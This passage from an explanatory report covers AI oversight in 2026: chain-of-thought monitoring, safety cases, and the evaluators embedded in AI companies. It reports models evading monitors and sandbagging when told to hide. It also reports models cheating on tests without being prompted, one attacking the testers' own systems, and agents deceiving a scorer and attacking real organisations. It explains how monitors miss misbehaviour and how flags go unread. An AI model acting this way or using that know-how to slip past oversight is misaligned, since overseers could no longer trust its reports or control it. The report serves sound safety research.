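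How many calculations a model can do in a row without passing through something people can read depends on its design. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure the longest such run, using a Google DeepMind paper's term for it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write that nobody has confirmed that any leading model reasons in a hidden internal form instead of text. But companies have an incentive to build one, because it could be faster and more capable. Press reports said that Astra's design lets it do more reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

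Reading a model's reasoning raises d, the chance of being noticed and stopped in the earlier calculation, but only at steps that need written reasoning. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 95% of attempts at each step and can retry freely, and a monitor leads people to stop the plan on 10% of attempts that involve written reasoning. If all 20 steps need written reasoning, the plan succeeds 11% of the time. If the model can do 15 of them without it, and nothing else gives the plan away, the plan succeeds 58% of the time. These percentages are invented, but they show that the monitor's value depends on how much the model can do without writing.

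### How much models can do without writing

Testers can measure what a model can do without written reasoning by making it answer immediately and comparing its results with the time people need for the same problems. AISI did this with competition mathematics, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the results. Without written reasoning, Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

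AISI warned that Astra's figure could be too high if some of the problems had appeared in its training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a September 2026 analysis, used a wider range of tasks, including coding, puzzles and languages. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 task sets, so many of the tasks were too easy to show its limits.

A standard calculation on the 31 sets with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers didn't trust this figure, because they had few long tasks. They added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail them all, and got a horizon of about 19 minutes. They concluded that the true horizon was between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

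A commenter objected that Astra might well succeed at some real tasks of two to four hours, which would make the upper limit too low. The objection is fair because the upper limit depends heavily on tasks that nobody ran. The lower limit is more secure, because dropping them only raises the estimate. The estimate for competition mathematics alone, which needed no such tasks, was about 24 minutes, with a 95% range of 17 to 41 minutes. This fits AISI's figure.

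Astra's horizon was much shorter for other skills, at under two minutes on chess puzzles and crosswords. Its unwritten reasoning was also unreliable on longer tasks. At an 80% success rate, the overall estimate fell from about 19 minutes to a minute and a half. However, an agent that can retry without being noticed may not need to be reliable.

Two models can't establish a trend, but an eightfold increase from one to the next is large, and the September analysis also found that progress had sped up considerably. In discussions of the analysis, one person thought that even four minutes of hidden planning could be dangerous, while another doubted that an hour would be enough to plan far ahead and get past good monitors. These horizons may not carry over to planning an attack, because an attacker has to discover many of the necessary facts along the way, while a mathematics problem supplies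 them all at the start.

OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning, so the tests show how much the model could leave unwritten rather than how much it does in ordinary use.

### Whether the writing reflects what the model is doing

Even long written reasoning may leave out what led a model to its answer. Davies and Bearman explain that a model may settle on an answer first and then produce a plausible justification. In a test with health questions, OpenAI found that adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's written reasoning read as though it had reached them independently.

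Testers also measure how well a model can control its reasoning by asking it to follow arbitrary rules about style or wording while it works on a problem. A model that can follow these harmless rules might also be able to leave something incriminating out of its reasoning. In AISI's tests, Astra followed the rules 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared passages of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens) and got 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Models have less control over longer reasoning, which a difficult plan would need.

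OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra's control improved so much during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. Penalising a model for its written reasoning at this stage is a known danger because, as Davies and Bearman point out, the model may learn to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra. If so, avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning informative.

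Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its own reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still readable. After adjusting for length, the company found it no better than an earlier model at controlling its reasoning. AISI could generally follow Astra's reasoning, although it was more compressed than GPT-5.6 Sol's and contained more unclear phrases.

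### What monitors caught in tests

OpenAI compared monitors given only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. When nobody had asked the models to hide anything, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those given only the actions. Astra's reasoning was less useful to the monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less. The gap largely closed when OpenAI compared passages of equal length, but it remained in a few tests.

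OpenAI then told the models to do something forbidden in a simulation and keep it hidden. The results depended on the task:

| What the model had to hide | What the monitors detected |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of simulated OpenAI systems | A sensitive monitor that saw reasoning and actions missed almost none of it. Astra got past monitors that saw only reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. |
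| A hard mathematics problem, solved during other work | A monitor that saw reasoning and actions always noticed when Astra was working on it. |
| Deliberately wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge | A monitor that saw only reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. |

The mathematics result is the best direct support for the idea that a hard enough plan will show in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needed written reasoning to solve, and Astra could not disguise that reasoning as something else.

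Deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect, because a wrong answer given on purpose looks the same as an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch this reliably. That weakens any inability argument for a model like Astra, since a poor test score is evidence of inability only if the model was trying.

These tests show what Astra can do when told to hide, not how often it would hide without being told. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff, with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra may have behaved better, but the monitor relies partly on written reasoning, which has become less informative, so it may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. Missed cases probably explain only part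 of the difference, because many serious actions are obvious without the reasoning.

### The institute's warning in May

AISI had warned of this kind of change four months before Astra's release, in the report *Loss of Oversight*. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. They concluded that current ways of overseeing AI systems depend on conditions that are likely to weaken unless developers act.

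UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, lists four places to look for signs of trouble: a model's internal calculations, its chain of thought, its actions, and its messages to other agents. The researchers found more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. They warned that some of this decline could go unnoticed because companies don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

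According to Taylor's summary of *Loss of Oversight* (2026), chain of thought is currently the most informative of these signals. Monitoring only a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Examining a model's internal calculations could eventually provide some of the information that now comes from its written reasoning. Companies have begun to use simple versions of this method, but more advanced versions are not yet ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

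The experts disagreed about whether models that reason internally would become dominant. They also disagreed about whether monitoring and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm, in which case losing the chain of thought would matter much less. The report's forecasts are judgements, but Astra's results are early evidence that one of the expected losses has begun.

Davies and Bearman looked for five kinds of information in what companies had disclosed up to mid-October 2026, including whether a model's reasoning is readable and how much harmful behaviour the monitors miss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of this information, but not all of it. The companies also used different tests, so outsiders could not easily compare their models.

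### OpenAI's plan for wider monitoring

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the chain of thought of agents that its staff used for coding, and gave less attention to research work. It now aims to cover all work where a model has access to tools, including training and tests. The monitors check the reasoning and actions together for signs of deception, sabotage, data theft and attempts to bypass security.

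The most serious alerts reach staff at any hour, who can end the test or training run. OpenAI is working on a system that would stop a test if nobody responded quickly. When it released Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools.

OpenAI says this system would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If that is right, the alert would have come by early on 10 July, at least nine days before the one that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

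The estimate is plausible because the agents' reasoning was very explicit, even about their attempts to deceive the automatic scorer. But OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened, and a similar attack by a model that reveals less in its writing might take longer to detect. An earlier alert also helps only if people act on it, and on 27 June they did not.

### Cost, false alarms and unread flags

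Monitoring requires a second model to read what the first one writes and does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost" for monitoring customers' use of Astra. A company could save money by checking only a sample or using a cheaper monitor, but it would probably miss more warning signs.

Another limit is that monitors usually read a session after it has finished, when the harm may already have happened, as Golchin and Wetter (2026) point out in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested whether four models would report their own misbehaviour as it occurred. When reporting was optional, the models did so in only about 16% of the cases that called for it. The misbehaviour included flattery and cheating on tasks rather than attacks, but the result suggests companies can't rely on models to report themselves.

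In the simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's attempts as serious and another 13.62% as minor. If a company ran a million such tasks a day and a person needed ten minutes to check each flag, about 13 people working eight-hour days could check the serious flags, but the minor ones would need more than 2,800. In practice, a company would have to leave most of the minor flags to software or not check them.

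The monitor must rank its flags correctly. At OpenAI, a flag with the highest priority pages the security team, while lower ones are less urgent. In the sabotage tests, Astra sometimes avoided the highest priority. A real case like this could wait in a queue while the agent carried on, even though the monitor had flagged it. False alarms make ranking harder. The monitor's highest severity level is for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan, and outside artificial tests of the monitor, every flag at that level had been a false alarm.

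Outsiders have begun to check whether such systems work. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report that one METR employee spent three weeks in March testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. They want independent assessors to work inside AI companies continuously, checking both whether the monitors raise flags and whether people review them. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give assessors this kind of access.

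Outsiders without access to a model's full reasoning may see only a summary of it, or nothing. When AISI tested Astra through the service that customers use, up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated cyber tasks. AISI had planned to use these summaries to monitor its cyber tests. If an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, only the attacker can read its reasoning, even if it writes out the whole plan.

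## From test results to a judgement about risk

A company deciding whether to release a model has to judge its risk from test scores, trial results and monitoring records. No score is enough on its own. If a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack, the testers know only that it failed with a certain budget and certain tools. To conclude that it could not carry out a real attack, they also have to argue that the simulation was realistic enough, that they tried hard to make the model succeed, and that the result will remain true while the model is in use.

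Engineers call this kind of reasoning a *safety case* when it is written out in full with the evidence for each claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that the first safety cases for advanced models would rely mostly on inability arguments, which are arguments that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing.

### The inability argument step by step

*Safety Cases* (2024), another early paper, gives the standard form of the argument. Testers begin by naming a harm specific enough to test, such as "a criminal with little hacking experience could use the model to take over a mid-sized company's network", rather than "the model is dangerous in cybersecurity". A *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, then lists the ways someone could cause that harm if the model had no restrictions.

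Next, the red team designs *proxy tasks*, safer exercises chosen so that a model unable to do them would also be unable to cause the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does this for cyberattacks. It links each imagined attack to proxy tasks, and the tasks to test conditions and results, so that a critic can see which link is weak. A model's failure on a proxy task proves very little if a real attacker could get around that step, for example by buying the missing piece or doing the work by hand.

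The testers then try to elicit the model's best performance. *Safety Cases* sets a high standard for this by requiring that the model still fail after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on the task itself, for example on human demonstrations.

The testers then have to show that the model falls short. At 95% confidence, a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. After a hundred failures in a row, the upper limit is about 3%. Even 3% may be too high if failures go unnoticed, because an attacker could keep trying and would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts.

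Finally, the argument needs a margin for progress, because people find better ways to use a model after its release and developers update it. Companies also need some warning before the next model arrives. Suppose a dangerous task would take an expert 40 hours and the best model's time horizon is 10 hours. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it will reach 40 hours in a little over nine months. If progress becomes twice as fast, it will get there in less than five months.

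Such a change in speed is realistic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A margin based on the older trend could run out in half the expected time.

The whole argument also assumes that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. If the team overlooks a way of causing the harm, the proxy tasks won't cover it, however carefully the testers run them.

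The claim that a model could not carry out an attack *unnoticed* is weaker than the claim that it could not carry out the attack at all, because it can be true of a very capable model if somebody would catch it. Proxy tasks usually measure only ability, and AISI's cyber ranges had no defenders. To support a claim about detection, testers need exercises in which a model tries to evade people or software trying to catch it. AISI has begun to test AI companies' internal monitors in this way.

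### Arguments from safeguards and dispositions

*Safety cases for frontier AI* also predicted that inability arguments would not last. Once a model can do something dangerous, its developer has to argue that nobody will use the ability to cause serious harm. That argument can rest on safeguards, such as classifiers and monitoring, or on the model's *disposition*, meaning how it tends to behave.

| Argument | Main claim | Typical evidence | What could make it wrong |
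|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause the harm | Failed proxy tasks | Poor elicitation, or a model that fails on purpose |
| Safeguards | The model could cause the harm, but people or software would stop it | Testers' attempts to get past the safeguards | A gap nobody tested, or an alarm nobody acts on |
| Disposition | The model could cause the harm but wouldn't try | Tests of behaviour and records of past use | A model that behaves differently outside tests |

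Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, use a similar division borrowed from criminal investigation. They ask whether a model, or an employee misusing one, has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Harm requires all three, so a company can in principle rely on the absence of any one.

The choice of argument depends on the threat. A model's good disposition offers limited protection against misuse, because the user already has a motive and may deceive the model about it. With an open-weight model, the developer can't enforce safeguards either, so inability is the only one of the three arguments that can still hold after release. It must hold for as long as anyone has the files.

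A developer can try to create that inability by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026, AISI tested this method on open-weight models that work with proteins. It found the method effective and selective, but the effect might not last if somebody trained the model further.

Safeguards may also stop working without the company noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on the company's report of that name. Anthropic had to revise its earlier judgement about known chemical and biological weapons. A risk judgement that relies on safeguards therefore needs regular checks that they are running, as well as tests of how well they work.

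Evidence of how a model tends to behave in one situation may not apply in another. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Yet in ordinary coding work, OpenAI's monitor had flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour less than half as often as it had flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be correct, which makes it hard to give a model a single rating for good behaviour.

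Companies often combine the three arguments, hoping that at least one will hold. If each had a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But a model that was good at hiding might defeat all three by failing ability tests on purpose, behaving well in tests of disposition and getting past the monitors. If there were a 3% chance that a model was doing this, the chance of all three arguments failing would be at least 3%, rather than 0.1%.

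### When tests stop being informative

A proxy task should be easier than causing the real harm, because failure at an easier task is stronger evidence that a model couldn't cause the harm. But models soon pass easy tasks, and passing one doesn't show that a model could cause the harm. The argument that a model is incapable can therefore fail long before anyone has shown the model to be dangerous.

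Tests in several fields have already *saturated*, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show what they cannot do. The August commentary reports that this happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research. Anthropic kept its rating of that risk at "low", but was noticeably less confident in it. Harder tests take months to build, and models can quickly become too capable for them, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra and AISI's hardest cyber range.

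Weak elicitation makes the problem worse because it can hide a model's ability until somebody else finds it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that better supporting software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A model that fails with the testers' software might therefore succeed with an attacker's. AISI has found that limits on computing power affect how fast models appear to be improving, so testers who set those limits too low may also leave the wrong margin for future progress.

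### Models that recognise a test

In April 2026, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. AISI had tried to hide this information, but the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

A model that knows it is being tested may still do its best, so test awareness doesn't necessarily affect an inability argument. It is a greater problem for arguments about disposition, because good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its main limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

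An inability argument is unreliable if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this. AISI has run an exercise comparing ten ways to detect it. Fine-tuning may help, since a model hiding an ability might improve suddenly after a few correct examples. But an honest model might also learn from the examples, so a sudden improvement wouldn't prove that the model had been holding back.

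*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) deals with a model that *schemes*, meaning it hides its real aims while pursuing them. A developer could argue that the model lacks the skills to scheme, or that it could not do serious harm even if it schemed. The second argument depends partly on the first, because a scheming model might fail the tests of harmful ability on purpose.

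The first argument has a weakness, since a model skilled enough to scheme might also hide that skill. Testers can partly address this by comparing a model with its predecessors. If a new model does much better than the last one at everything except the skills needed for scheming, they have reason to be suspicious.

### Every model tested tried to cheat

On 21 July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cyber tests, AISI counted it as cheating if a model broke a rule or went outside the limits of the task to take a shortcut. It did not assume that the model meant to deceive anyone. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but every one of them sometimes tried. The Decoder gives the rates:

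| Model | Share of test runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Some models cheated by searching the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that were not their target, including the ones they were running on, or probed the test software to see whether it would leak the answer. AISI used another model to search the records for cheating and warned that this search may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that training methods have a large influence.

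When AISI asked the models about what they had done, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. In some cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which is the safer error when testers are arguing that a model can't do something. But the result depends on how they score the runs where it cheated. Suppose a model solves 40 tasks out of 100 properly, cheats successfully on 14 and fails the rest. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 54% if it counts as success and 47% if the testers discard those runs. Counting cheating as failure can hide an ability, because the model might have been able to do the task properly.

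Real attackers don't have to follow a test's rules. A model that breaks into the scoring system has failed the exercise but shown that it can hack. Testers making a claim about what an attacker could do should report such cases separately instead of just removing them.

AISI reads the records by hand before publishing capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in its published scores. This review is slow and isn't always enough to make a result reliable. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

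One case was also an early warning. A setup mistake had made a test impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage, and AISI strengthened its security. Four days after AISI published this, its agents began their attacks on real people and organisations.

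### Anthropic's decision in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3, which included classifiers that block a narrow range of help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons, but it did not say that the model was dangerous.

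Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that, within a year, Claude went from scoring below leading experts on a test of solving virology problems to comfortably above them. It also describes controlled trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used Claude 4 models without safeguards, and others had only the internet. Biodefence experts gave the Claude users' plans much higher marks and found substantially fewer critical failures in them.

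The laboratory evidence was much more limited. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped, but all the participants, including those without Claude, did surprisingly well at the basic tasks. The pilot could not show that the model was useful or that a lack of practical skill would stop a beginner. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans were an imperfect substitute for real attacks, and helped pay for a larger laboratory study.

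The Active Site trial later found no significant benefit from models of that generation. Anthropic had to choose before this result was available, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, so the result does not show that the decision was wrong. If the company had waited for proof of danger before introducing the safeguards, people would have used the model without them in the meantime.

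Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. But as tests saturate, a company may be unable to rule out danger for any new model, whether the danger is large or slight. The rule then helps the company decide when to start using safeguards but is a poor guide to how strong they should be.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on whether AI companies could lose control of the agents they use internally. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. Outside testers usually see only the model that a company is about to release.

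METR studied the abilities and dispositions of agents inside AI companies, and the companies' monitoring. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. In Delaney and colleagues' terms, the companies could no longer rely on a lack of means or motive to prevent a rogue deployment, so a lot depended on denying the agents an opportunity.

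The July incident at OpenAI made this judgement look reasonable because it showed that agents could cooperate on something forbidden without the right people finding out. But those agents were part of tests that people had started, so it was not a clear case of a rogue deployment.

The word "minimal" also matters, because a small group of agents that runs unnoticed for a short time is much less dangerous than one that can keep running after someone starts looking for it.

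### A low risk, but weak reasons

In its August report, which covers February to July 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It supports that rating with all three kinds of argument. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. If such misalignment does exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

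Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

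That last criticism is serious, because a reassuring result means little if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance beforehand that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods give a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also give that rating 70% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" rating reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to about 8%. If they gave it only 10% of the time when the risk is high, the chance would fall to about 1%. METR could therefore agree with Anthropic's conclusion and still find its report inadequate.

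METR's agreement also rests on the models' limited abilities, the argument that will weaken first as models improve. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, partly for the same reason. Models improved greatly in the following year. If METR still finds the other arguments inadequate when models no longer have these limits, it will have little reason to keep agreeing.

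For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples included only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

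METR made a second, better-informed judgement in November, this time about AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and that Anthropic's report had understated how much research was accelerating.

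### Proposals for risk reports

Delaney and colleagues want every leading developer to write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Their main reason is that companies use their strongest models for weeks or months before the public sees them. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for six weeks before the company announced it. Internal models may also have fewer safety filters and more access to sensitive systems, such as the code used to train the next model.

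Under the proposal, a company would report on unsanctioned actions by its models and on misuse by its employees. For the models, evidence of means would include tests of research ability and covert reasoning. Evidence of motive would include past misbehaviour and "honeypot" tests, which give the model a tempting chance to do something forbidden. For opportunity, the company would describe what its agents can access and how well its monitoring works.

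Laws already require some of this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover risks from internal use and call for reports every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly overlaps with these laws, though it is less clear how far EU law applies to internal use. The American laws require companies to follow the plans they publish but set no minimum standard for those plans. A common format would at least let readers compare companies and see what any of them had left out.

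Detailed reports can also help attackers. Delaney and colleagues would send the part about employees to regulators in confidence, because it could show a malicious insider which protections to avoid. Such a report still depends on the company's knowledge and honesty. For example, Anthropic could not have disclosed its classifier gap during the months when it didn't know about it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

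Outside evaluators could check these reports better if they worked inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Outsiders, it says, can examine that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

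According to EconoTimes, six METR employees have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it could veto those of the October review. It can still require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site evaluators can follow up unexpected findings, talk to staff and examine sensitive systems more securely than from outside. They could also respond faster after an incident, because they would already know the systems and have the necessary permissions. Nuclear power, banking and food production already have on-site inspectors.

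Evaluators may come across the company's trade secrets or evidence of wrongdoing, and helping them takes up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before joining a competitor. In return, they want detailed public reports at least every quarter, a named senior employee who must respond to the findings, and a way for evaluators to take problems to the board, or the most serious unfixed ones to the government.

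*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties this close would probably have to refuse the job.

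METR's public criticism of Anthropic in October and November is some evidence that it can disagree with the company, but the criticism can't show whether those ties led METR to overlook or soften anything else. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank examiner has legal powers, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation. An evaluator without such powers may embarrass a company by publishing a warning but can't make it stop, so Anthropic's comparison with banking is only partly right.

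The November assessment of AI research also showed that an evaluator with deep access may be unable to explain its conclusions to the public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe much of what was missing, so readers knew where they had to trust METR, but they could not check its reasoning.

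Solaiman also noted that access doesn't guarantee expertise. Evaluators need to understand the systems they assess, and if each evaluator uses different methods, nobody can compare the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, distinguishes between running a company's safety work well, which seems achievable, and solving problems that may be beyond the company's whole approach. Embedded evaluators are better placed to help with the first. They can find a monitor that isn't running, but they may be no better than the company at telling whether a model is hiding its aims.

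These objections justify giving evaluators more independence and power, but not keeping them out. An outsider who finds a broken monitor is useful even without the authority to shut anything down. A law could guarantee access that a company now grants voluntarily. Illinois has gone part of the way by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, but those audits will check whether companies comply with the law, a narrower question than whether their models are safe. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would pay them and how they would stay independent.
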